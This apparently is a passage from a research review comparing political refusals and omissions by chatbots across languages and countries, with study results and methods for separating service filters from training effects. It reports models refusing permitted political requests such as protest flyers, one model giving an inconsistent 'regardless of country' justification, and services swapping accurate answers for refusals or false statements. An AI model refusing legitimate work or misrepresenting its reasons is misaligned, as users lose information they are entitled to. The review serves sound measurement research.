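Error messages and canned refusals suggest a filter outside the model, while refusals that the model generates itself suggest it was trained to refuse. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals, as Baidu's model occasionally did. Every model generated some refusals of its own.

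These categories are only a rough guide to the cause of a refusal. Some of the generated refusals were statements that the model didn't know the person, and one was a question about which of two men called Michael Collins the user meant. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) therefore reserves "censorship" for refusals caused by a request's political sensitivity rather than by ethical concerns or a lack of knowledge.

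GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, which fits moderation aimed at a domestic audience. But five other models refused most often in a language that isn't the main one in their developer's home market: Claude and GPT-4o in Chinese, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek in Arabic.

Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, which they defined as information that a model left out of its description of a politician but at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as accusations of war crimes. Baidu's model rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions, so counting only refusals would have made it seem more forthcoming than it was.

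An omission is even harder to trace to a cause than a refusal. The model may have learned to avoid the accusation, or the accusation may have been missing from its training data. Or the model may simply write short answers, as the three models with the most omissions did. Because most of the models were Western, the 80% rule also partly measures how far a model's descriptions differ from Western ones.

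### Chinese models and Chinese prompts

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tried to assess the relative influence of training data and government regulation. They asked four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and 2.8%.

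Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese training text were the main cause of refusals, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. Refusals were indeed more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. They concluded that training data can't fully explain the refusals.

This test assumes that Chinese text mainly affects a model's answers in Chinese. But when Waight and colleagues trained a model on scripted Chinese news, its English answers changed too. A developer that trains on a lot of censored Chinese text might therefore produce a model that avoids the same subjects in both languages.

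Pan and Xu's second test compared all 145 questions with the 30 least sensitive ones. On those 30, the Chinese and American models behaved much more alike. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese models refused simply because they were less capable. It doesn't rule out training data as the cause, though, because censorship removes text about sensitive subjects in particular and so would leave the largest gaps in the training data on those subjects.

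The timing of China's rules on generative AI gives another clue. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Waight and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers about China were usually more favourable in Chinese than in English. If GPT-4o almost never refuses such questions, as its zero refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study suggests, blocked answers can't explain much of that difference. However, the two studies used different questions, and Pan and Xu's keyword method counts only short refusals, so it would miss a long evasive answer.

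### A filter caught in the act

Users occasionally see a chatbot's draft answer before a filter removes it. In January 2026 Policy Genome, an organisation that tests chatbots for disinformation, published results for six chatbots, including Yandex's Alice. According to Euronews (2026), the test used seven questions about Russian disinformation narratives, such as the false claim that the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged.

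Policy Genome's founder reports in the Kyiv Independent that Alice refused 86% of the questions in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. The European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* adds that Alice refused none of the questions in Russian. The founder also recorded Alice writing that Russian forces were responsible for the crimes in Bucha and replacing the answer with a refusal seconds later.

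The recording shows that the model could produce the accurate answer and that something in the service then withdrew it, so a gap in the training data can't explain that refusal. But Alice refused six of the seven questions in English (86%), so the results don't show whether it would otherwise have endorsed the propaganda about as often as in Russian or hardly at all.

The pattern is also the reverse of what Noels and colleagues found for YandexGPT, which refused most often in Russian. They used an earlier model and asked for descriptions of people, so both results can be right. The Bell's *Russian "Trolls" turn to Western AI for their disinformation campaigns* reports that developers of Russian AI services make them refuse questions about the war to avoid breaking military censorship laws, which gives a motive for some of the refusals.

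### Refusals that depend on the country

Moderation can also vary when the prompt language stays the same. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, tested ten models in March 2026 (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). It sent all the requests in English from an Australian internet address. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

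When the Board asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The difference varied widely between models:

| Model | Refusals, restrictive places | Refusals, permissive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
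| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this design with that of Waight and colleagues, who asked questions in several languages. The Board's results can't show whether a Thai speaker would get more refusals than an English speaker, but they do show that a study comparing languages has to keep the subject constant. If its Thai questions were about Thailand's king and its English ones about Britain's, researchers could mistake an effect of the subject for one of the language.

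The Board switched off the optional content filters of the two cloud services it used, so those filters didn't cause the refusals. The models more likely learned to refuse during training, but the Board says it can't determine whether the pattern comes from training data, later training or deliberate restrictions.

The models' own explanations don't help to tell the two effects apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". It then made all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

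Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with such protections. A rule based on local law would not produce this result. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as sensitive because so much text about it concerns the dispute with China.

The Board's other result shows how refusals can affect a comparison. The Board asked the models yes-or-no opinion questions, such as whether the user should support a government, and found that they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the permissive places. But the models refused 41% of the opinion questions in both groups, and the Board scored only the questions they answered. Models that rarely refuse, especially Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast, therefore account for most of the result.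 Equal refusal rates don't solve the problem, because the models might have answered the refused questions differently for the two groups. Depending on those missing answers, the true gap across all the opinion questions could fall anywhere in a range 82 points wide.

### Why the two causes overlap

Censorship can affect a model before its developer moderates anything. If a government deletes accounts of a protest, developers can't include them in a training corpus, and the model may later avoid the subject or get it wrong. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model's output described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The model could have invented this because its training data contained almost nothing about Liu, or because later training steered it away from the truth.

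Written Chinese allows a partial test of this effect, because mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. A 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, cited by Noels and colleagues, found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in simplified characters, but not when prompted in traditional ones. Western developers have little obvious reason to moderate the two scripts differently, so the avoidance plausibly comes from censored text in the pretraining data rather than from moderation by developers.

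Models also learn refusals from data. Developers include sample refusals in post-training, and they sometimes train on answers from other companies' chatbots. When Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama on conversations with GPT-3.5, for example, OpenAI's moderation became part of the training data for a Meta model.

A single regulation can affect both training data and moderation. China's rules require companies to use lawful training data and to prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. Pan and Xu quote an official account of a 2025 enforcement campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content. If a Chinese model became less critical of the government after that campaign, both changes could have contributed.

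A more precise question is therefore whether a difference arises in pretraining, in post-training or in the service around the finished model. Researchers can test some of these stages separately.

### What four designs can identify

| Design | What stays the same | What a difference shows | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same model locally and through the developer's service | Pretraining and post-training | The effect of filters and standing instructions | Pretraining and trained refusals |
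| Compare base and instruction-tuned versions | Pretraining | The effect of post-training | Trained refusals and other changes to the answers |
| Add pretraining text | The starting model and later training | That such text can change answers or refusals | How much similar text affected a commercial model |
| Score refusals separately from answers | Nothing inside the system | How often each language gets refusals, and how large a gap they could hide | All the causes |

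The first design requires open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) used it on DeepSeek V3 in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They ran the model on their own servers and queried it through DeepSeek's programming interface from 12 countries, using sensitive statements in 13 languages. They distinguished hard moderation (outright refusal) from soft moderation, such as evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and false information.

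DeepSeek's online service applied soft moderation to 26.8% of answers and hard moderation to 3.5%, compared with 23.2% and 4% for the local copy. The paper's abstract reports more soft moderation in the local copy, but its detailed results consistently show more in the online service. Most of the moderation persisted when the model ran without that service, so it must come from pretraining or post-training.

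The difference between the online and local versions was larger than average on some subjects. For statements about religion in China, the total moderation rate was 41.4% online and about 24% locally. Part of this gap could be due to chance, because the researchers randomly chose half of the statements for each topic and may not have given both versions the same ones.

The averages also include hate speech and sexual content, and the definition of soft moderation is broad. A model that disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people counted as moderating its answer. These figures therefore don't measure how much political information DeepSeek withholds.

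Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that moderation often happens early, because moderated answers took a median of 3.3 seconds to arrive, compared with 6 seconds for other answers. But the moderated answers were also less than half as long, and shorter answers take less time to write, so the speed alone isn't evidence of a separate filter.

The second design would show whether a language gap already exists in the base model. For example, running Tam's comparison of the two versions of Llama 3.1 in two languages would show whether post-training had the same effect in both languages. It wouldn't show whether refusals or some other part of post-training caused any difference.

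The third design gives the best evidence that text can cause a gap, as in Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted news. Researchers could also use it to test whether refusals come from pretraining. They would train one copy of a model on a censored collection of articles and another on the same collection with the deleted articles restored, give both the same post-training, and count each copy's refusals in each language.

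Only the developers of closed models such as GPT-5.2, Claude or Gemini could use these three designs, because outsiders have no access to the weights, the base versions or the training process. Outsiders can only score refusals and answers separately and use two methods that partly narrow down the cause.

One way to tell the effects of moderation from those of training data is to switch off any filters the service lets users disable, as the Oversight Board did. Noels and colleagues compared Gemini with its optional filters on and off and found many more refusals with them on. However, they had to use two different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

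The other way to tell the effects apart is to change the user's location and keep the language the same. Lipphardt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its answers to statements about German politics when they queried it from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. A model's pretraining doesn't change with the user's location, so a reliable difference would have to come from the service, for example from local filters or a different version of the model.

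### A gap between French and English

The same reasoning applies when a chatbot seems to have different political leanings in French and English. In a hypothetical test, researchers ask it 100 questions about taxing wealth in each language.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in favour | 60 | 55 |
| Answers against | 35 | 15 |
| Refusals | 5 | 30 |
| Share in favour among visible answers | 63% | 79% |
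| Possible share without refusals | 60–65% | 55–85% |

The visible answers are about 15 points more left-wing in French, but the true gap could be anywhere from 25 points further left to 10 points further right. If the model is closed, an outsider can't narrow this range much more.

If its weights are open, a researcher can run the model locally. Should the French refusals fall from 30 to 5, the service was responsible for most of them, and the new answers would show how much of the gap was due to selection. If the refusals stay at 30, they come from the model itself. The next step would be to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions:

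Effect of post-training on the gap = gap in the instruction-tuned model − gap in the base model

If answers were 3 points more left-wing in French for the base model and 15 points for the instruction-tuned model, post-training would account for 12 of the 15 points. The other 3 could come from pretraining or from a translation that changed the meaning of the questions. The base model would need examples to follow, as in Haller and colleagues' method.

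There is little direct evidence about moderation in French. Noels and colleagues included French among the six languages they tested, and they don't report an unusually high refusal rate in it for any model, including the French-made Mistral. Lipphardt and colleagues didn't test French, but they found that the rate of outright refusals across all their topics was 6.7 percentage points higher in German than in English. Moderation can therefore differ between two Western European languages that both have plenty of training text.

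In some comparisons of French and English, refusals are too rare to matter much. In the study by Weeber and colleagues, the average gap between the two languages could fall anywhere within a 3-point range for the six original models, depending on what the missing answers would have been. For the politically trained versions, which gave fewer usable answers in French, that range is 17 points.
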